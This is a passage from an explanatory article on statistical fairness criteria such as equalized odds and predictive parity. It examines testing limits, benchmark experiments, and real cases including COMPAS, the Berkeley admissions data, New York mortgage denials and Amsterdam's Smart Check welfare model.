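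The penalty multiplied the error by 15 to 20, which is somewhat suspicious. With these coefficients, a linear formula using the weights that work for Gaussian noise would raise the lowest possible error by at most 75%, and it would satisfy equalized correlations, the weaker condition on covariances. Either removing the remaining dependence adds a great deal of error, or the networks lost far more accuracy than necessary.

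Tang and Zhang also tried linear regression under the equalized correlations constraint, which is closer to what their theorem covers. They plotted the predictions against A for cases within a narrow range of Y, and the predictions still clearly depended on A with both kinds of noise. A penalized neural network showed the same pattern on data with Gaussian noise but nonlinear relationships, so Gaussian noise doesn't guarantee a solution outside the linear model.

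### Why passing a test proves little

With a yes-or-no outcome, an auditor can separate repayers from defaulters and run an ordinary test of independence on each group. Sutherland (2026) proves in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that this approach can keep the rate of false alarms at any chosen level and, with enough data, detect every violation. With a continuous outcome, usually only one applicant repaid each exact amount, as He, Pogodin and colleagues point out in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025), so the auditor has to compare applicants who repaid similar amounts.

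An audit that pools applicants by ranges of outcomes can report false violations or miss real ones. Suppose a lender predicts every repayment perfectly, and the auditor pools everyone who repaid between $5,000 and $6,000. If most of group 1's repayments in that range are close to $6,000 and most of group 2's are close to $5,000, the predictions will differ between the groups, and the auditor will report a violation that doesn't exist. Narrower ranges reduce this error but contain fewer applicants, which makes real violations easier to miss.

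Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that if a test keeps false alarms to 5% for every continuous distribution that satisfies the criterion, it detects any given violation at most 5% of the time. Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee. For each distribution, their false alarm rate eventually falls to 5% as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for every distribution. Sutherland proved that even for these tests, there are always violations that the test detects barely more than 5% of the time, however much data the auditor collects.

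Useful tests are still possible. Sutherland constructs one that, given enough data, reliably detects every violation above a chosen size. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) describes the extra assumptions researchers make to get useful tests, such as that the distributions of the two variables change smoothly with the conditioning variable. An auditor can therefore hope to rule out large violations, but not every violation.

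Tang and Zhang used the kernel-based conditional independence test, which Zhang helped develop in 2011. It predicts A and Ŷ separately from Y, then checks whether the two prediction errors are related. To set the rate of false alarms, analysts rely on how the test's result is distributed in large samples when equalized odds holds. The test's developers had sketched a proof of this distribution, but they now agree that the proof has a gap.

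He and colleagues studied how this test fails in practice. In one simulation, the two sets of errors were positively related at some values of the conditioning variable and negatively related at others. The lending equivalent is a model that favours group 1 among people who repay little and group 2 among people who repay a lot. A simpler test that averages over all values misses these effects because they cancel. The kernel test can detect them, but only if the analyst makes a good choice of how close two values must be to count as similar. With the usual choice, which suits the prediction step, the test often missed the dependence.

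The test also raises too many false alarms. In another simulation, He and colleagues used 200 records to fit the two predictions and 200 to run the test, with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate was 21% when both variables depended on the same feature, and 10% when they depended on different ones. This happens because the predictions are imperfect, and if both fitted formulas make mistakes in the same places, their errors look related. If the test set grows but the formulas stay equally inaccurate, the test will eventually report a violation almost every time.

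He and colleagues saw the same sensitivity on real photographs when they reran an experiment that tests whether a masked part of a face contains further information about a person's age. With a network pretrained on a large collection of images, the p-values stayed above 5%. When they trained the same network from scratch, it was less accurate and the p-values fell for every part of the face.

These problems limit what we can conclude from the "8 of 10" and "9 of 10" in the table. In another simulation, Tang and Zhang trained networks on 200 records and tested them on 100 to 3,000. The deterministic networks failed the test for equalized odds at every test-set size. The randomized networks passed often only when the test set was not too large compared with the training set. The most natural explanation is that they also violate equalized odds, but by too little to detect with a small test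 set, although false alarms from the test could also contribute to the failures.

Randomness in the predictions makes violations harder to detect. If it doubles the spread of predictions among people with the same outcome, an auditor needs about four times as many records to find the same difference between the groups' averages. Some of the randomized networks' advantage may therefore come from making a violation harder to detect rather than removing it. An estimate of the violation's size would be more informative than a count of passes. Tang and Zhang plot one such measure but acknowledge that it is hard to translate into differences between distributions.

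### Crime rates in American communities

Tang and Zhang repeated the comparison on Communities and Crime, a benchmark dataset with 1,994 records. The task is to predict a community's rate of violent crime from census information, and the protected attribute is the share of residents who are Black. They split the data at random 20 times, training on 80% and testing on the remaining 400 or so records.

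With neural networks, the randomized version again tended to have higher p-values than the deterministic version, whose p-values were no longer always close to zero. The violations may be smaller in these data, or 400 records may be too few to detect them. Tang and Zhang present the results only as plots. The 20 splits reuse the same communities, so their results are not independent.

Adding a random input to linear models did not help, which is what Tang and Zhang expected of independent noise. This is also modest evidence against the blurring explanation, because strong blurring should have raised the linear model's p-values too.

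### A simulation with yes-or-no outcomes

Tang and Zhang's cleanest experiment uses their two-valued example, in which the only deterministic rules that satisfy equalized odds are approving everyone and refusing everyone. They drew samples of 500 people, trained classifiers based on logistic regression, and repeated the experiment ten times. The violation of equalized odds is the largest difference between the groups in either the true or the false positive rate.

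| | No fairness constraint | Deterministic | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Violation | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The randomized classifier nearly eliminated the violation of equalized odds and was almost as accurate as the deterministic one. But both accuracies were close to the 50% of a coin flip, and the best randomized rule that satisfies equalized odds exactly is 60% accurate.

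The comparison also makes deterministic rules look worse than they are. In the lending version of the example, the lender could approve people with X = 1 in group 0 and people with X = 0 in group 1. The false positive rates would be 40% in group 0 and 30% in group 1, and the true positive rates would be 60% and 80%. This deterministic rule has an accuracy of 65% and a violation of 0.20, both better than those of the deterministic classifier in the table. Ordinary logistic regression can't represent the rule because it adds the contributions of A and X, so X has to affect the prediction in the same direction in both groups. For the same reason, a random mixture of such models that satisfies equalized odds can reach an accuracy of only about 57%.

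Part of the 0.34 violation therefore comes from the choice of model rather than the lack of randomness. A lender might also reasonably prefer 65% accuracy with a violation of 0.20 to 60% accuracy with no violation.

### When near equality is enough

Discussing conflicts between criteria in *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that people who use these models rarely need exact equality and might accept a difference of two, five or even ten percentage points between groups. In experiments on five real-world datasets, they found many models with only small differences between groups in false positive rate, false negative rate and precision, even when base rates differed moderately.

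A lending example shows how this is possible.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Repayers approved | 350 of 500 (70%) | 296 of 400 (74%) |
| Defaulters approved | 150 of 500 (30%) | 156 of 600 (26%) |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 70% | 65% |
| Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 30% | 19% |

The groups' base rates differ by ten points, but their precision and their two error rates each differ by less than five. This is consistent with Chouldechova's identity, which rules out only exact equality. The lender used small differences in the error rates to bring the precisions closer together. The measure in the last row, which is not one of Bell and colleagues' three, still differs by 11 points.

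Near equality can also be too easy to achieve. With these base rates and a tolerance of ten points, a lender who approves everyone passes on all three measures, since the error rates are equal and precision is 50% in one group and 40% in the other. Bell and colleagues found that the criteria can become easier to satisfy when there are fewer loans to give out. Part of the reason may be that having few loans limits how high the true positive rates can go. If a lender has 50 loans and each group contains 500 repayers, neither group's true positive rate can exceed 10%, so the two rates can't differ by more than ten points even if every loan goes to the same group.

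Bell and colleagues' result shows that the conflict theorems are not a reason to give up on meeting several criteria at once, but a model that meets them within the margins may still not be useful or treat the people it refuses equally.

### What fairness methods do to the total

Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity helps explain Bell and colleagues' finding, because when the outcome is yes-or-no, a more accurate model has a smaller net total of miscalibration and imbalance to distribute. Elzayn and Goldin examined this in practice on four benchmark datasets: COMPAS, Adult (predicting whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars), German Credit, and Bank Marketing (predicting whether a customer opens an account). They left the protected attribute out of the features and recalibrated every model for the whole population.

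They first trained four kinds of model with more and more features. As accuracy improved, the total of miscalibration and imbalance shrank, closely following the predicted line. Since the identity is a theorem, this mainly confirms that samples of this size are large enough to estimate its terms. The split between miscalibration and imbalance was less regular, and some parts changed sign as they added features.

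The second experiment, which is more informative, used methods from two widely used software packages, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Some methods change the training data, some constrain training, and others adjust the finished predictions. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which made the total larger.

In a logistic regression trained with an adjustable penalty on imbalance, increasing the penalty reduced imbalance but increased miscalibration and the total of the two. Penalizing imbalance only among people with a positive outcome, which corresponds to equal opportunity, also reduced imbalance among people with a negative outcome on some datasets. On COMPAS, it reversed the direction of that imbalance, replacing one disparity with another.

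A larger total is not always worse, because the total lets gaps in opposite directions cancel out, and because someone who cares more about equal error rates than calibration may accept worse calibration in exchange. Elzayn and Goldin report these results as charts and don't count how many methods enlarged the total. Still, a lender who adopts one of these methods should afterwards check calibration as well as error rates. Bell and colleagues show that models with small gaps on several measures can exist, but these experiments suggest that standard methods, which usually target one measure, won't necessarily find them.

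### Adjusting finished predictors on eight tasks

Narla (2026) tested Fairlearn's version of Hardt and colleagues' adjustment, which uses separate and partly randomized thresholds for each group, in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. In an earlier comparison on benchmark data, Tang and Zhang found that Hardt and colleagues' method produced the smallest violations of equalized odds among several published methods, though not the lowest error.

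Narla applied the adjustment to two or three kinds of model on each of eight tasks. The table gives the equalized odds gap before and after the adjustment. This gap is the largest difference in true or false positive rates between any two groups.

| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.701 → 0.654 | 0.686 → 0.731 | 1.000 → 0.659 |
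| Income | 0.728 → 0.314 | 0.732 → 0.836 | 0.767 → 0.417 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.543 → 0.060 | not run | 0.528 → 0.007 |
| Passing the bar exam, race not an input | 0.543 → 0.061 | 0.524 → 0.472 | 0.518 → 0.016 |
| Default on consumer loans | 0.038 → 0.047 | not run | 0.053 → 0.049 |
| Default on agricultural loans | 0.005 → 0.047 | not run | 0.073 → 0.177 |
| Use of healthcare | 0.034 → 0.030 | 0.053 → 0.071 | 0.056 → 0.039 |
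| School mathematics results | 0.204 → 0.188 | 0.263 → 0.180 | 0.314 → 0.114 |

The gap shrank in 15 of the 21 cases, grew in six, and never reached zero. Narla treats a demographic parity gap below 0.1 as broadly acceptable. With the same threshold for equalized odds, the adjustment brought four models below 0.1, all of them trained on the bar exam data, and pushed one above it.

Narla's main finding is that the adjustment reduced the demographic parity gap in 9 of 14 cases among models with an initial gap above 0.2, but increased it in three of four cases among those with an initial gap below 0.05. The equalized odds results are similar. Three of the six increases in the gap were on the two loan tasks, where the gaps were small to begin with, and the other three were for random forests.

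With unlimited data, this adjustment can always satisfy equalized odds, even if only trivially, so these failures are not evidence that the criterion is unattainable. Narla's checks suggest more ordinary causes.

The COMPAS test set contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A group of one can only have an error rate of 0% or 100%, so the largest gap between groups is almost meaningless when such a group is included. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduces the initial gap for gradient boosting from 1.000 to 0.296.

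Narla chose the thresholds using the same records that had trained the model. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can fit its training records almost perfectly, so thresholds that look right for those records may be wrong for new ones. With this method, the random forest's demographic parity gap on the school data rose from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla instead set aside a quarter of the training data for choosing thresholds, the gap fell from 0.235 to 0.007. Narla did not report the same check for equalized odds.

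A small initial gap can also be misleading. Before adjustment, gradient boosting predicted default for fewer than 4% of consumer borrowers, although 20% defaulted. A model that flags almost nobody has similar error rates in every group, much as a trivial predictor does. When Narla imposed demographic parity, the adjusted model flagged about 40% of borrowers at every level of income. Part of that increase came from a software setting that gave equal weight to accuracy among defaulters and repayers, so the before-and-after figures don't isolate the effect of the fairness constraint.

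## Evidence from deployed systems and real decisions

The COMPAS benchmark comes from a dispute about a tool in daily use. In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, where judges used its scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

### The COMPAS dispute

Most people booked into the county jail answered a questionnaire, and COMPAS turned the answers into several risk scores. Race was not an input. The disputed score predicts whether someone will commit a new misdemeanor or felony within two years. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

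In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica matched scores from 2013 and 2014 with later arrests and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. A false positive is therefore a defendant who got such a score and had no new arrest within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
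| **False positive rate** | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| **False negative rate** | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| **Precision** | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Northpointe, the developer, replied that a higher-risk label meant nearly the same thing for both groups, as the last row shows. It called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" in groups with different score distributions.

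Chouldechova's identity shows that COMPAS could not have had both equal precision and equal error rates, given that the groups' reoffending rates differed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides of the COMPAS dispute were right, each about a different measure. Both sides' numbers were correct, but that doesn't settle which measure a court should care about.

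Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, discovered that both sides had also used faulty data. ProPublica kept non-reoffenders only if it could follow them for two years, but it kept reoffenders whatever their screening date. This added 998 reoffenders. Without them, the reoffending rates fall to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and precision falls to 55% and 49%, respectively. The false positive rates don't change, because they concern only non-reoffenders, and the false negative rates barely change. The correction leaves ProPublica's main finding intact and slightly weakens Northpointe's reply, since the gap in precision grows from four points to six.

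None of these figures establishes whether race itself influenced the scores. ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants with the same age group, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates that Black defendants' scores are 12% to 19% higher than other people's when other characteristics are equal, and presents this as causal evidence. But COMPAS doesn't use race, so two defendants with identical inputs would get identical scores. The gap must come from inputs that the analysts did not hold equal. Those inputs might be stand-ins for race or legitimate signs of risk, and the estimates don't distinguish between the two.

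### Could COMPAS have met equalized odds?

The dispute illustrates the conflict theorems well, but equalized odds was attainable in this case. The labels were informative for both groups, so Hardt and colleagues' adjustment could have equalized the error rates.

For example, the county could have relabeled a random 15% of higher-risk Black defendants as low risk and a random 19% of low-risk white defendants as higher risk. Both groups would then have had a false positive rate of about 38% and a true positive rate of about 62%. Wrong labels would have risen from 2,147 to about 2,360 among 6,150 defendants. Precision would have stayed at 63% for Black defendants but dropped to 51% for white defendants, so the labels would no longer have had the equal precision that Northpointe was defending.

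A useful predictor can satisfy equalized odds, but few people would want a court to do what that requires.

### Infra-marginality

Northpointe's reply contains a more general objection to comparing error rates, which statisticians call infra-marginality. As in Hedden's coin example, error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, so they can differ between groups even when a court knows everyone's exact risk and applies a single threshold.

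Suppose a court flags everyone whose risk of reoffending is above 50%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 10% risk | 500 | 200 |
| People with a 40% risk | 0 | 600 |
| People with a 70% risk | 500 | 200 |
| Base rate | 40% | 40% |
| **True positive rate** | 350 of 400 (87.5%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |
| **False positive rate** | 150 of 600 (25%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |

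The two groups have equal base rates here, so no conflict theorem applies, yet group 1's false positive rate is two and a half times group 2's. The court's treatment of people near the 50% margin reveals its standard, but the error rates average over everyone, and group 1 has more people far above the margin.

The court could equalize the error rates by randomly choosing 300 of group 1's 500 high-risk people and not flagging them. It would then flag every member of group 2 with a 70% risk but only two fifths of the members of group 1 with the same risk.

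In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023), Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argue that rules of this kind can harm the groups they are meant to protect. One of their examples is diabetes screening, where a test is worth the inconvenience only for people at sufficient risk. Equal false positive rates would require doctors to test the same share of people without diabetes in every racial group. If one group has more people at high risk, doctors would have to leave some of those people untested, or test people in other groups who have little to gain.

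The Broward scores fit this explanation. White defendants' scores were concentrated at the low end, while Black defendants' were spread evenly, so any single cut-off would flag a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants. The size of the gap also depends on the cut-off. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged, rather than twice as likely.

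ProPublica replied that the tool looks different to the people it misclassifies. The statistician Andrew Gelman told its reporters that a score might be unbiased for the sentencer, but "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased". In the example, even though the difference can be explained, someone in group 1 who will not reoffend still bears a 25% chance of being flagged, compared with 10% in group 2.

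The objection also assumes that the risk estimates are accurate, but COMPAS was not very accurate. It correctly ranked a random pair of defendants only about 64% of the time. Among defendants with a high score, 61% of men reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women, so a single threshold held women to a stricter standard. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

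How much of the harm from mistakes one group should bear is a question for legislators as much as statisticians, and infra-marginality doesn't settle it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention a 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups, but the bill did not pass.

### What the records leave out

ProPublica could count arrests but not crimes, and the difference can matter. Suppose that half of each group reoffends, and that a tool flags 70% of reoffenders and 30% of everyone else in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. Suppose also that the police catch 80% of group 1's reoffenders but 40% of group 2's, regardless of what the tool predicted.

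| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True reoffenders | 500 | 500 |
| Arrested | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged, among people arrested | 280 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Flagged, among people not arrested | 220 of 600 (37%) | 360 of 800 (45%) |

If police watch one group more closely than another, an auditor who relies on arrests can find unequal base rates and false positive rates even when both are equal in reality. The group watched less closely appears to have more false positives, because more of its reoffenders avoid arrest and are counted as people who did not reoffend. If police in Broward County were more likely to arrest Black reoffenders than white ones, the true gap in false positive rates could therefore be wider than ProPublica reported. But if the reoffenders who escaped arrest mostly had low scores, the true gap could be narrower.

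Arrest data also make it harder to compare people with similar risk scores. ProPublica found that Black defendants had higher rearrest rates than white defendants in every risk category. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) uses the same records to test whether time to rearrest differs by race after accounting for risk scores, and treats a difference as a sign of other influences. These could include heavier policing and real differences in behaviour, and arrest records alone are not enough to separate the two.

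A lender has a bigger problem, because it learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. All the repayers and defaulters in its records are people it approved, so the true positive rate and false positive rate calculated from those records would be 100% for every group. Precision depends only on approved applicants, so the lender can check predictive parity from its own records but not equalized odds.

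To estimate its error rates, the lender could approve some applicants at random or find out whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. It could also assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same features, but that assumption fails if loan officers used information they didn't record. Barenstein's correction was easier because ProPublica had selected people by outcome, which leaves the error rates within each outcome almost unchanged, whereas selection by an earlier decision can change them considerably.

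The decision can also change the outcome, as when a defendant in jail cannot reoffend. Corbett-Davies and colleagues list versions of equalized odds that compare people by what would happen under a particular decision, such as release. These versions suit courts better, but checking them requires further causal assumptions because nobody observes what would have happened under the other decision.

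### Berkeley admissions with a hidden confounder

Even complete records of a decision can mislead if an unrecorded variable influences it. In the classic case, from 1973, Berkeley's graduate programmes admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and 35% of the 4,321 women. In 1975, Bickel and colleagues compared men and women within each department and found no pattern of discrimination by admissions committees.

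The statistician William Kruskal objected that something unrecorded, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both where people apply and whether they get in. Department choice is then a collider:

sex → department ← residence → admission

Comparing applicants within a department opens this path, and the result can hide discrimination. Suppose a department admits 60% of resident men and 20% of nonresident men, but only 50% of resident women and 10% of nonresident women. If half of its male applicants and three quarters of its female applicants are residents, it admits 40% of each sex. It would appear to treat men and women equally, although each woman's chance of admission is ten percentage points lower than that of a man with the same residency status.

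Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, looked for discrimination while allowing for such a confounder. Their test doesn't detect the confounder itself. It checks whether the data are compatible with sex having no direct effect on admission. For each department d, this requires

(larger of the two sexes' shares who applied to d and got in) + (larger of the two sexes' shares who applied to d and were rejected) ≤ 1

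If sex has no direct effect, each person either would get into the department or would not, regardless of their sex. The first share cannot exceed the proportion of people who would get in, and the second share cannot exceed the proportion who would not. These proportions add up to 1, and they are the same for men and women if the hidden variable is unrelated to sex.

Bhadane and colleagues applied the test to the six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data and found no violation in any. They conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these records, because the data could have arisen without discrimination but do not rule it out.

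The test was almost certain to give this result. A department can violate the inequality only if its share of all male applicants and its share of all female applicants add up to more than 100%, and none of the six attracted more than about a third of either sex. The data would have passed even if every department had admitted all of its men and rejected all of its women. The reanalysis therefore weakens the 1975 conclusion without supporting the opposite one. Better evidence would require measuring the likely confounders, such as residence and qualifications.

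### Direct and indirect gaps in mortgage denials

Hidden causes raise the same difficulty in lending. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) studied 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022, from 82,721 white and 6,744 Black applicants. Lenders denied 9.5% of the white applicants and 17.0% of the Black applicants.

The study divides the gap in denials into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is how much more often lenders would deny Black applicants than white applicants if both groups had the same range of finances as white applicants in similar neighbourhoods. The indirect part comes from differences in finances between the groups. Rajamanickam estimated both parts from a random sample of 30,000 applications.

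| Part of the gap | Estimate (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 7.9 | not given |
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| – through debt relative to income | 2.4 | not given |
| – through credit score | 1.6 | not given |
| – through income | 1.4 | not given |
| – through loan size relative to property value | 0.7 | not given |

Rajamanickam calls the direct estimate a conservative lower bound on discrimination. That is too strong, for two reasons.

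The first concerns hidden confounders. The paper's causal diagram includes unmeasured influences, such as inherited wealth, on both applicants' finances and lenders' decisions, and Rajamanickam says the method allows for them. But the proof replaces the denial rate that *would* result from giving people certain finances with the rate observed among people who have those finances. The two rates are equal only if nothing unmeasured affects both finances and denials. If inherited wealth affects both, finances are a collider between race and wealth, and holding finances fixed opens a path from race to denial through wealth. The estimated direct effect of race could then be too high or too low.

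The second problem is that the public mortgage data don't contain credit scores. Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate when a loan was approved and from the stated reason for denial when it wasn't. The inferred score therefore depends partly on the decision it is supposed to help explain.

The paper also gives an E-value of 1.68 for the direct effect. An unmeasured confounder could therefore explain the whole effect if it were associated with both race and denial by a risk ratio of 1.68, roughly a 68% higher probability. By the same formula, a risk ratio of about 1.1 would bring the lower end of the confidence interval to zero. The E-value doesn't cover confounders of finances and denial, which are the ones in the diagram.

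The finding that most of the gap arises through differences in finances is more plausible than the exact split. Neither part of the gap measures a violation of equalized odds, because the data do not record who repaid or would have repaid. Rajamanickam cites a 2022 comparison of fairness criteria that recommends equalized odds for credit scoring, but nobody could check that criterion with these mortgage records.

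### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam had better information about outcomes when it tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that excluded gender, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained counts of the model's correct and incorrect flags from the city. The table gives the results for the first version. The true positive rates can be calculated from the other figures.

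| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| **False positive rate** | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| **True positive rate** | 59% | 44% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |

The pattern resembles the one in COMPAS. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones, yet flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants.

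The city chose to equalize the last row, the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, rather than aim for equalized odds, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. This share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of applicants who don't need investigating. About 40% of non-Dutch and 53% of Dutch applicants in these data don't need investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of each group, the false positive rates would therefore still be 35% for non-Dutch and 26% for Dutch applicants.

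The city's measure does have a practical advantage, because officials can calculate it by investigating only the applications that the model flags. To calculate a false positive rate, they also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order.

To reduce the gap, the city reweighted its training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities. It did the reverse for the other applications. Wrong flags were then almost equally common in both groups. The gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also narrowed, but the gap in the reliability of flags widened. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this difference grew after the reweighting.

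An accurate enough model can at the same time narrow the gaps between groups in false positive rates, in the reliability of flags, and in how often each group gets flagged. Lighthouse Reports is therefore wrong to describe such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, and to say that narrowing the first gap must widen one or both of the others. The gap in flagging can also shrink along with the gap in error rates, even when the gap in reliability grows. If non-Dutch applicants had had the same two error rates as Dutch applicants, the gap in flagging would have fallen from 18 percentage points to about two, while the gap in the reliability of flags would have grown from six points to 11.

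In mid-2023, the city tried the reweighted model on live applications, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. It was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city shelved the project that November.

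Lighthouse Reports could not establish why the bias reversed. One possible reason is that the training data were unlike the real applications. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city's measure can change with such differences even if the model's error rates stay the same, because it depends on how many applicants in each group have done nothing wrong. The labels were also a weakness, since the city admitted that deciding which cases deserved investigation was partly a matter of interpretation.

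Caseworkers were also biased. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the first model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals. An advisory council that included welfare recipients objected to the project on grounds that comparing error rates could not address, arguing that running an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

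The Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. Its entry for the tool, *Researchworthiness*, still includes the city's claim, written before the pilot ended, that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice does on almost all sensitive characteristics.
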